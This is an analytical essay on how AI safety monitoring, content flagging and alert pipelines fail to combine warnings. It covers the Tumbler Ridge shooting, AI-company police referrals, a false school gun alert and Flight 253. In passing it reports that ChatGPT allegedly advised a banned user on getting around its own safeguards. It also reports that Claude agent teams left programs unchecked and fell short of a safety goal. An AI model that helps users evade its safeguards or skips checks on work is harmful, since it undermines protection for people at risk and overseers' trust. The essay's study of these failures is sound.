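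### Summaries of summaries

A count of flagged messages discards their content. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization keeps some of it by summarizing single interactions and then summarizing those summaries. Sumers and colleagues developed the method to monitor computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and designed the second stage specifically to combine signals.

Each first-stage summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world result, and details such as the language. A second model uses these summaries to write a report, typically on one user, that describes the types of use and their potential harms. The model also cites representative interactions and assigns a harm tier, which determines whether a person looks at the report.

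This method can recover patterns that a sum of scores can't. The second model could distinguish eight messages about one short story from eight separate expressions of distress. It can also detect harms that nobody listed in advance, because it is instructed to flag anything overtly harmful. During the computer-use launch, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms didn't explicitly cover. Anthropic used the method alongside ordinary classifiers, mainly against abuse such as spam and fraud, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a user in distress.

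The first summary is the weak point because the model writes it from a single interaction, which doesn't show which details will matter later. If a student spends an hour on chemistry and mentions once that nothing seems worthwhile, a reasonable summary might be "help with chemistry homework". The remark could be the student's twelfth like it this month, but the second model receives only the summaries, so it can't count remarks they omit. Its citations don't solve this, because they lead back only to interactions that already looked important.

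Repetition protects against random omissions. If each summary had an even chance of keeping a passing remark about mood, at least three of the twelve remarks would survive about 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the instructions lead the first model to leave out such remarks every time. The second model also can't detect that the remarks are becoming more frequent unless the summaries record when the user made them.

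Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage is harder to evaluate than the first. They measured its precision and recall against the decisions of reviewers who had started from the same reports. If a report left out a harm, the reviewer would probably have missed it too, so the measured recall may be too high. The test would be fairer if some reviewers read all of a user's original interactions before seeing the report, but this would take longer and intrude more on the user's privacy.

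A pipeline could reduce the loss by attaching the classifier's flag count and dates to each summary, which takes almost no space. If the company still has the original conversations, the pipeline could also summarize them again when the second stage finds a possible problem, this time focusing on that problem.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has since adopted a narrower kind of summary. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

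OpenAI tested the updates on difficult simulated cases. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 30% to 45% of cases or from 60% to 90%.

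In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect every later conversation that uses it. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

Here, the model that talks to the user combines the information. With a safety summary, it can refuse a request that would otherwise look harmless, or steer the user toward help. OpenAI doesn't describe these summaries as a trigger for human review, so ChatGPT could still detect a crisis without anyone else being alerted. Alerts to parents partly fill this gap, but only for teenagers with linked accounts. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive notifications, which will help only if the user has chosen someone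 beforehand.

### The privacy of a lasting record

The objection to person-level monitoring is that recognizing a crisis across months of conversations requires keeping a record of people's most private troubles. Most of those people are in no danger. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of a million such users, strangers might read the intimate conversations of 5,000 people. The record could also leak, contain mistakes or end up in court. Users who expect to be watched may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would then have no chance to direct them to help.

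Sumers and colleagues write that human review of unflagged traffic raises potential privacy concerns, and Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted by eWeek, warned that human moderation would too. According to the news summary *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

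One reply is that much of the record already exists. ChatGPT's memory was on by default, and the family alleges it built a detailed psychological profile of Adam. Using such a record for safety seems easier to justify than using it only to increase engagement. Still, a user who accepts personalized answers hasn't necessarily agreed to a risk assessment, particularly one a stranger may read.

Another option is to limit what the company keeps and who sees it. Anthropic applies the same access controls to its summaries as to the original text, and OpenAI's notes are narrow and expire. But expiry can hide a trend. If everything had been deleted after 30 days, the records in April would have shown 20 flags a week but not the two or three a week in December, so the increase would have been missed. Keeping only weekly totals would preserve the trend without the text, although a count of someone's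 self-harm flags is still sensitive health information.

The intrusion also depends on what follows a flag. A more careful reply from ChatGPT shares nothing with anyone new, while a human review, a message to a parent and a call to the police each reveal more. A company can therefore accept more false alarms when a flag only makes ChatGPT more careful than when it leads to a call to the police. Whether users should be able to opt out, as they can with memory, is a harder question. Some of those at greatest risk would probably opt out, but a record that nobody can switch off needs much stricter limits on its use.

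## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: flagged, reviewed, banned and not reported

In the Raine case, hundreds of message flags allegedly never reached a person. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a different ChatGPT user's account for violent conversations. People read the conversations and the company banned the account, but managers decided not to tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. At least 25 other people were wounded.

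### What happened in June 2025

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack. O’Leary wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

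*OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a disagreement that the letter doesn't mention. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, in which the user had described gun violence over several days. Some thought a real attack was possible and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management declined.

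In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, the federal force that polices Tumbler Ridge, and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these claims.

The right fix depends on which account is true. If some worried employees wanted OpenAI to go beyond its written criteria, the criteria were too narrow. If the team applying the criteria thought the case met them and managers overruled the team, new criteria may not help much, because managers could overrule the team again.

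*‘Horrifying’* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cites a September report in the magazine Mother Jones about the reason for the ban. The magazine wrote, without disclosing its sources, that the user had asked about mass-killing scenarios targeting a famous real shopping mall. If that is correct, the conversations did name a target, though not the one she later attacked.

### The second account

OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, including people banned for violence, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. Since her name was apparently enough to find the account, OpenAI's records may already have contained information linking the account to her.

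The ban made this failure more serious. A manager who thinks a plan isn't imminent can change that judgment if the user's later messages become more specific, but a ban closes the account where those messages would have appeared. After the ban, OpenAI could learn more only if the user opened another account and the company linked it to the old one. Without that link, the second account would appear to belong to a new user with no history.

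Mother Jones reported that conversations about mass violence continued on the second account and that ChatGPT gave advice on getting around its own safeguards. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any flag on that account, so it is unclear whether the monitors missed those conversations or flagged them without anyone recognizing the user.

| Link in the pipeline | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
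| Automated detection | Flagged the first account | OpenAI |
| Human review | Led to a finding that the user had broken the rules | OpenAI |
| Staff discussion | Some employees urged a call to the police | Wall Street Journal |
| Decision on referral | No referral | OpenAI; British Columbia alleges that leaders overruled the reviewers |
| Ban | Closed the first account | OpenAI |
| Repeat-account detection | Missed the second account | OpenAI |

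### How the threshold discarded the signal

Under OpenAI's test, the risk of serious physical harm to others had to be both credible and imminent. A convincing plan to hurt people next year would therefore fail the test.

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. The earlier criteria therefore seem to have depended on those details, although she doesn't specify whether a case needed all of them.

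An invented example shows how much such a requirement can discard. Suppose reviewers read the violent conversations of 100,000 users a year, ten of whom are planning an attack. Among the planners, 60% mention a target, 70% a means and 20% a time. Among the others, who include novelists and people venting anger, the figures are 20%, 50% and 5%. If the details occur independently of one another, these are the results:

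| Details required for a referral | Planners referred, out of 10 | Other users referred |
|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing | 0.8 | 500 |
| Any two of them | 5.1 | 12,500 |
| Target and means | 4.2 | 10,000 |

In this example, the software and the reviewers find all ten planners, but requiring all three details for a referral excludes about nine of them. The timing requirement causes most of this loss, because few people who are months away from an attack write down a date. Requiring any two details instead refers about six times as many planners, but also 25 times as many harmless people.

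Real reviewers weigh far more than three details, so they should do better than this. But requiring a threat to be imminent still works against early warnings. In June 2025 the attack was about eight months away, and Van Rootselaar may not have had a definite plan yet. Even if OpenAI's managers were right that nothing was imminent, the police would still have missed information they could have used.

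O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the revised criteria if it discovered the account now. She also wrote that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the revision came before the attack. If so, the account may have met the new criteria before the attack, when its case was already closed. A lower threshold helps with closed cases only if somebody reviews them again, and the letter doesn't mention a review of old bans. Reviewing a year of accounts banned for violence would be much less work than screening new traffic.

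In its April 2026 description of the revised process, OpenAI still reserved referrals for imminent and credible risks. It had changed what evidence could meet that test, so a user no longer had to spell out a plan.

### Records that nobody combined

OpenAI's managers had only part of the evidence. Canadian police had visited the shooter's home before the attack and had once removed firearms. The officers didn't know about the ChatGPT conversations, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its managers knew about the firearms. The Decoder reports that the shooter had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. If the Mother Jones report is accurate, OpenAI and Roblox each had a record of violent scenarios set in a mall.

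The police file was a separate source of evidence, unlike a second AI monitor reading the same chats. In the invented example, suppose police have removed firearms from the homes of 10% of planners and 0.1% of other users. A records check on everyone referred under the "any two" rule would pick out about 13 people. About one in 25 of them would be planning an attack, compared with one in 2,400 before the check. Police could investigate these people first, but the check would not be a good reason to ignore everyone else, since 90% of the planners would have no such record.

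OpenAI can't search police files, so only a referral could have brought them together with the chats. Yet the threshold required OpenAI to be confident from the chats alone before it made one. A company will set a lower threshold if it treats a referral as a request for missing information rather than as the end of its inquiry.

It is hard to know what a call to the police would have achieved. British Columbia argues in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The police might have found weapons, or started a file that made a later warning more urgent. They might also have visited, found nothing illegal and left. They already knew the home, and the attack was still months away.

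### Promised repairs and a count without a baseline

In the February letter, OpenAI promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police to speed up referrals. It also promised better detection of returning users, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses to detect violence. Better detection of returning users addresses something that failed in this case. The threshold checks matter for other cases, but the software did flag this account in June 2025.

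OpenAI announced more changes on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious with information open to misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. It will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI is working on automated ways to intervene, including ending the chat, when a conversation suggests a fixation on violence. These measures can work without a referral, but they don't alert anyone outside OpenAI to the danger.

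In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

Without earlier figures, the count can't show whether the new criteria led to more referrals. It also can't show what share of referrals involved a real threat, because OpenAI didn't publish what the police found. For a case like Tumbler Ridge, the most useful figure would be the number of times reviewers recommended a referral and managers declined, because a rise in referrals might only mean that reviewers are recommending more cases while managers reject the same share as before.

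### Anthropic's referrals in autumn 2026

In several cases, Anthropic did report users. On September 26 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's monitoring sent the statements to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident. By September 30 she faced a felony charge for a written threat. The court set her arraignment for November 2.

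The user Anthropic reported to the police told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, takes this to mean that she didn't know employees could read her chats. The sheriff's office had a named target and a mention of a new gun, and it could check both, though a charge doesn't show that she would have attacked anyone. Wilkins contrasts the case with Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had also read the conversations months before the attack but didn't report them to the police.

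The Florida conversation was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware report linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). One of the others was in San Francisco, where a user allegedly threatened Anthropic's CEO. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic reported the Florida and San Francisco conversations voluntarily, without having published a threshold for either.

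A referral in South Korea was a false alarm. On November 24, a man in his 40s who was annoyed by Claude's answers wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent the message and his user information to the FBI, which told the South Korean police. On December 2, officers went to his home in Namyangju, near Seoul, to look for explosives. They found nothing hazardous, and the man said he had been joking. The police closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

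*韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报), adds that he had also threatened to send explosives by courier, that the police had traced him through his IP address, and that a tactical unit stood by during the visit. Eight days passed between the message and the visit. The newspaper reports that Anthropic passed the case on promptly, so the later handovers probably took most of that time. The man was innocent but had armed police at his home. If he had meant the threat, he would have had more than a week to send a parcel. Direct contacts of the kind OpenAI promised Canada could shorten such a delay, but they wouldn't make the original judgment more accurate.

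These cases suggest that Anthropic is willing to report threats that may not be serious, but they don't establish that its threshold is lower than OpenAI's. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than OpenAI's test because it covers property and doesn't require imminence, but it permits sharing without setting a rule for when to share. The users in San Francisco and South Korea had threatened Anthropic or its CEO, so outsiders can't tell whether a vague threat against a school would get the same response.

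The outcomes don't measure precision either. One case led to a charge, one led to nothing, and the result of the San Francisco case isn't known. Cases that lead to an arrest or a police raid are also more likely to reach the news than cases an officer closes after making a call.

### Why a company might decline to call

OpenAI's decision looks worse because everyone now knows what the user did. In June 2025 its managers had seen violent text, but no attack had happened. They may have had similar discussions about many other users who never hurt anyone, which would not have made the news. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many accounts looked equally alarming at the time. Calling the police about all of them would have been easy to justify if there were five, but much harder if there were 50,000.

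Attacks are so rare that most referred users will probably be harmless. A referral can still bring armed officers to their door, or leave them with a lasting police record or a criminal charge over words they thought nobody would read. These visits also leave officers less time for other work. Institutions tend to lower their thresholds after an attack, as US agencies did after the attempted bombing of Flight 253 in 2009, and the people harmed by the extra false alarms have little influence over the decision.

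The privacy objections to monitoring people in crisis also apply here, and they are stronger when a flag can lead to a police visit. Some users would move to a service that monitors less, where the few who are dangerous might go unnoticed.

These are strong arguments against referring every violent conversation, but they are weaker in a case that had already alarmed several of the people who read it. OpenAI could also have taken steps short of an immediate referral to police, such as watching for a new account from the same user, setting a date to reconsider the case, or asking an outside expert on violence to read the conversations. It has since promised versions of some of these steps.

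### Lawsuits, inquiries and a duty to report

British Columbia and the local school board are suing OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. The case rests on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Victims and their families had already filed similar claims in California. Weichel reports that in September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of those claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The province's attorney general answered that OpenAI decided in the United States not to warn the police.

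A duty to report would change the company's incentives. At present, a company that reports an innocent user may lose that user's trust and attract bad publicity, while strangers bear most of the harm from a missed attacker. Liability would make the company pay for some of that harm. It could also lead to too many reports. If a company were liable only for the attackers it failed to report, its safest policy would be to report every borderline case and leave the police to assess them.

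A narrower duty could avoid some of this. The law could require a company to apply stated criteria, record why it chose not to refer a case and let an auditor check a sample of those decisions. The company would then be liable for ignoring its own process, not for failing to predict a crime. This would help most if managers did overrule their reviewers, because the record would show who disagreed and why. It would help less if everyone correctly applied a poor threshold.

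Canada has not settled the question. In September, after the Mother Jones article appeared, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make individuals and companies more clearly accountable for what an AI does. The federal government responded that the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). The proposed change mainly concerns chatbots that help someone commit a crime. A duty to tell the police what a user has written would be a separate law.

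Access to the evidence is also in dispute. *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (Hitchins, 2026) reports that the RCMP described its investigation as "active and ongoing" in July. In September the force announced that every company it had asked for information had complied. But OpenAI refused to give the chat records to the provincial government.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. In February, the office asked the company for its policies, practices and details of the shooter's interactions with its products. When OpenAI didn't comply, the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*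 (2026).

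## A cancelled school gun alert that still brought armed police

OpenAI's managers decided not to call the police about the future Tumbler Ridge shooter, and nobody overrode them. In Baltimore County, Maryland, school safety officials correctly decided that a gun alert needed no police response, but armed officers came anyway.

On October 20, 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert Gun Detect, an AI system that searches school security camera images for objects resembling firearms, raised an alert about him.

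### From alert to handcuffs

When the software flags an object, staff at the vendor, Omnilert, look at the image and either filter it out or forward it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). They forwarded the image in this case. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed the images and canceled the alert. Under the district's rules, nobody was to take any further action.

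The principal had received the same alert by text message. She opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image, but didn't notice the cancellation. At 7:17 she contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

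The account of the stop comes from a lawsuit that the students filed in November 2026, which no court has tested. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the students' account. According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered the four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said. The officers were acting on an image that was 19 minutes old, and Allen told Griffin (2025), a local reporter, two days after the incident that he had already put the bag in his pocket when they arrived.

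### Who held the alert

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

| Person or system | What they had | Authority over the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's software | Camera images, scored as 90% likely to show a gun, according to the lawsuit | Could raise it |
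| Omnilert's monitoring staff | The flagged images | Could filter it out before it reached the district |
| Two district safety officials and the police facilitator | The same images | Could validate or cancel it |
| Principal | The alert and video, plus a cancellation she hadn't noticed | None; she received alerts "for awareness" |
| School resource officer | The principal's report | None in the alert system, but could call the precinct |
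| Responding officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | None in the alert system |

On paper, the district's checks ran in series, so the software, the vendor's staff and the safety officials all had to agree before anyone called the police. In practice, anyone who received the alert and was worried enough could start a police response, so the pipeline also had an unwritten "any flag" rule.

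By 7:06, the police department's own facilitator had helped cancel the alert, but the officers who began arriving at 7:23 did not know this. The message also became more certain as it was passed on. The principal's text reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a commentary on the case, but the patrol officers heard a report of a person with a weapon.

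### Why the cancellation didn't catch up

A cancellation message reaches only the people on the recipient list when someone sends it. The resource officer and the precinct learned of the alert 11 minutes later, through a text and a phone call outside the Omnilert system. Only the principal could have passed the cancellation on to them, and she hadn't seen it. The lawsuit alleges that she sent the officer a screenshot, which would not have shown any later change to the alert.

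A correction therefore has to reach everyone the alarm has reached, including people who hear about it secondhand. Sending more messages is unreliable. Suppose each of 15 recipients independently has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation. The chance that all 15 notice is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, so more often than not at least one person still believes the alarm. With five recipients, the chance rises to 77%. Most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police, but a single call is enough to bring armed officers to the school.

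It is safer to store the alert's status in one place and have people check it before they act. A link to the live alert, unlike a screenshot, could show the word "canceled" across the image. The precinct could also have asked the safety office about the alert while its officers were driving. The officials had needed about two minutes to judge the images, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, so this check need not have delayed the response.

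The safety office should not have the only say over whether to call the police, because its staff could cancel a real threat by mistake and the software can miss a gun entirely. A student injured in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gun. A principal who sees a gun must be able to call for help, whatever the system shows. But she and the police should both know when her call overrides a cancellation, because the police may want to approach a disputed sighting differently from a confirmed one.

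The same problem arises when AI companies refer users to the police. Anthropic's report on the man in South Korea passed through the FBI and the South Korean police over eight days. If Anthropic had concluded on the second day that he was joking, its correction would have had to pass through both agencies to reach the officers at his door.

### The inspector general's findings and the vendor's reply

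The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag alone. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. The report also found that the software "did not show any bias", since it detects objects and doesn't take race or gender into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, which the finding about the software doesn't cover.

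Investigators found that weaknesses in the school's procedures allowed people to pass canceled alerts to the police as possible active threats. Bureau of AI describes this as a failure in the delegation of authority. The district expected administrators to work directly with its central safety staff, but nothing stopped the principal from going to the resource officer instead. She told investigators that she had tried to contact the safety staff, but it isn't clear whether she tried before or after she contacted the officer.

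The findings on training are less certain. School staff told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district had no attendance logs to prove it. There had been only a few meetings and no individual training. Bureau of AI writes that the principal was apparently never trained, which goes further than the Banner's report that records were missing.

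The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. Training alone would do little to fix the problem, because investigators found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation, and even a well-trained principal could make that mistake. The app could prevent it if the status stays visible when the user zooms in.

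Omnilert says its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. A spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The company also says everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. Even if all of this is true, the design allowed a careful user to miss the cancellation while examining the evidence, so working as designed is only a partial defense.

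The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the system's alerts in the district were false positives. According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required a call to the police. If both rates cover the same period, every 10,000 flagged objects led to about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't all mistakes. Still, a principal who received an alert had good reason to expect that it wouldn't require the police, and to check its status before acting on it.

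### Three ways extra checks can backfire

*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, describes a chain of human failures in which Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. One explanation for such chains is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others could also act.

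The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) worked out a broader version for nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts were urging Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* he argued that more guards could produce less security, in three ways:

- **Common causes.** Extra guards help only if they fail independently. A single bad instruction can mislead all of them, and each new guard is another person who might help an attacker from inside.
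- **Shirking.** Guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully themselves.
- **Overcompensation.** An organization that feels safer may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

All three effects are possible, but their size has to be determined empirically. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security force as it added guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how real guards behave. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledged. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

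Common causes explain little of what happened at Kenwood. Everyone who judged the alert used the same camera images, but the images were good enough for a careful viewer to recognize the false alarm, as the three officials did within two minutes.

Shirking is a better explanation for some links than for others. Omnilert's staff may forward doubtful images more readily because the district will look at them again. The officers may have assumed that someone had verified the report, and the lawsuit alleges that none of them had reviewed the footage. But the principal studied the video and then acted, although her role was only to be aware of the alert. A simpler explanation for her part is that she didn't see a message on a small screen. No published finding establishes that anyone skipped a check because they expected someone else to make it.

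Overcompensation is plausible but equally unproven. A district with several layers of human review can tolerate software whose flags seldom require the police, and can send its alerts to many people. The district praised its "multi-tiered approach" after the report came out. To show that the layers had made the district less careful, one would have to compare how staff handled reports of weapons before and after it introduced the system in 2023.

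### Teams of AI agents that checked less

Unlike a reconstruction of one evening, an experiment can separate these explanations by varying who is responsible while keeping the task the same. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. In the main task, either a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager, who divided the work, and eight coders, who each wrote one part and couldn't message one another. All nine ran on the same Claude model.

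The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms, but the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 patients. The agents had to choose between the goals, so the experiment measured how far teams departed from the choice a single agent made.

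Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's capability or from its gap on another task.

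Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The designs that helped most made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Having only a lead gave uneven results on two of the five models. The improvement was more reliable when the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing the work.

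To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, ordinary teams did all three less often than single agents. The researchers then used a regression over all five models to estimate how much of each design's advantage over an ordinary team these behaviors accounted for.

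| Design | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Left after accounting for testing, discovery and repair | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 6 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15 | 14 | 6% |
| Team with lead and document | 32 | 12 | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting someone to check the whole program. The document hardly changed how often agents checked, but probably made each coder more cautious within their own part.

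This is good evidence that dividing a task can lead capable agents to leave the whole unchecked. The evidence that checking explains the gap in scores is weaker. The researchers assigned the team designs but not the testing and repairs, so another difference between runs could have affected both the checking and the score. The model that labeled the transcripts had to support its labels with quotations, but it also knew each run's final result, which may have influenced them. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the agents tested were Claude models.

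The experiment only partly supports the wider explanation for Kenwood. Its agents did too little because a problem lay outside their assigned work. Officers do something similar when they respond to a report without checking the alert behind it, as do intelligence analysts when none of them is clearly responsible for a lead, which happened before the attempted bombing of Flight 253. The principal made the opposite mistake when she acted outside her role. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that take the initiative can also cause harm. Telling every recipient of a gun alert to take personal responsibility might have produced more calls to the precinct.

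The district also had something close to a safety lead, since only its safety office could validate or cancel an alert. In the experiment, though, the lead could edit any file in the finished program. At Kenwood, the safety officials could close the alert in Omnilert, but the district's published procedure gave them no way to call off officers whom someone else had sent. The students are asking the court to bar the district from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee's case page, *Omnilert*. A cancellation procedure would also need the police department's agreement, because its dispatchers and officers would have to check for cancellations.

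## Flight 253: a centre built to combine warnings that did not combine them

At Kenwood High School, everyone who judged the gun alert looked at the same few images. The US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), by contrast, has to find connections among thousands of reports a day from many agencies. In late 2009, US agencies had information about both Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, and the plot he was part of, but the NCTC did not connect it. On December 25, he boarded Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives hidden in his clothes. The bomb caught fire instead of exploding, injuring him and two other passengers.

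### Why the center exists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators found that US agencies had kept much of their terrorism intelligence in separate systems. Senator Collins (2010) recalled in *Intelligence Reform* that the director who nominally led these agencies had little authority over them. A 2004 law gave the NCTC the main responsibility for "analyzing and integrating" everything the government knew about terrorism. The NCTC also keeps the central database of known and suspected terrorists. In written testimony in *Intelligence Reform*, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NCTC said the center had access to more than 30 networks holding over 80 collections of data (Blair and Leiter, 2010).

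Under the law, both the NCTC and the CIA had a duty to analyze terrorism intelligence from all sources. A White House review (2010) calls this overlap intentional redundancy, which should have given the government a second chance to uncover a plot.

### The warnings

Most of the intelligence arrived between mid-October and late December 2009 and concerned al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Senator Joseph Lieberman listed the fragments at a hearing printed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Intelligence Reform--2010* (2010). One report described an unnamed Nigerian training with the group, another mentioned plans for an attack around Christmas, and a telephone intercept referred to a terrorist called "Umar Farouk", with no surname.

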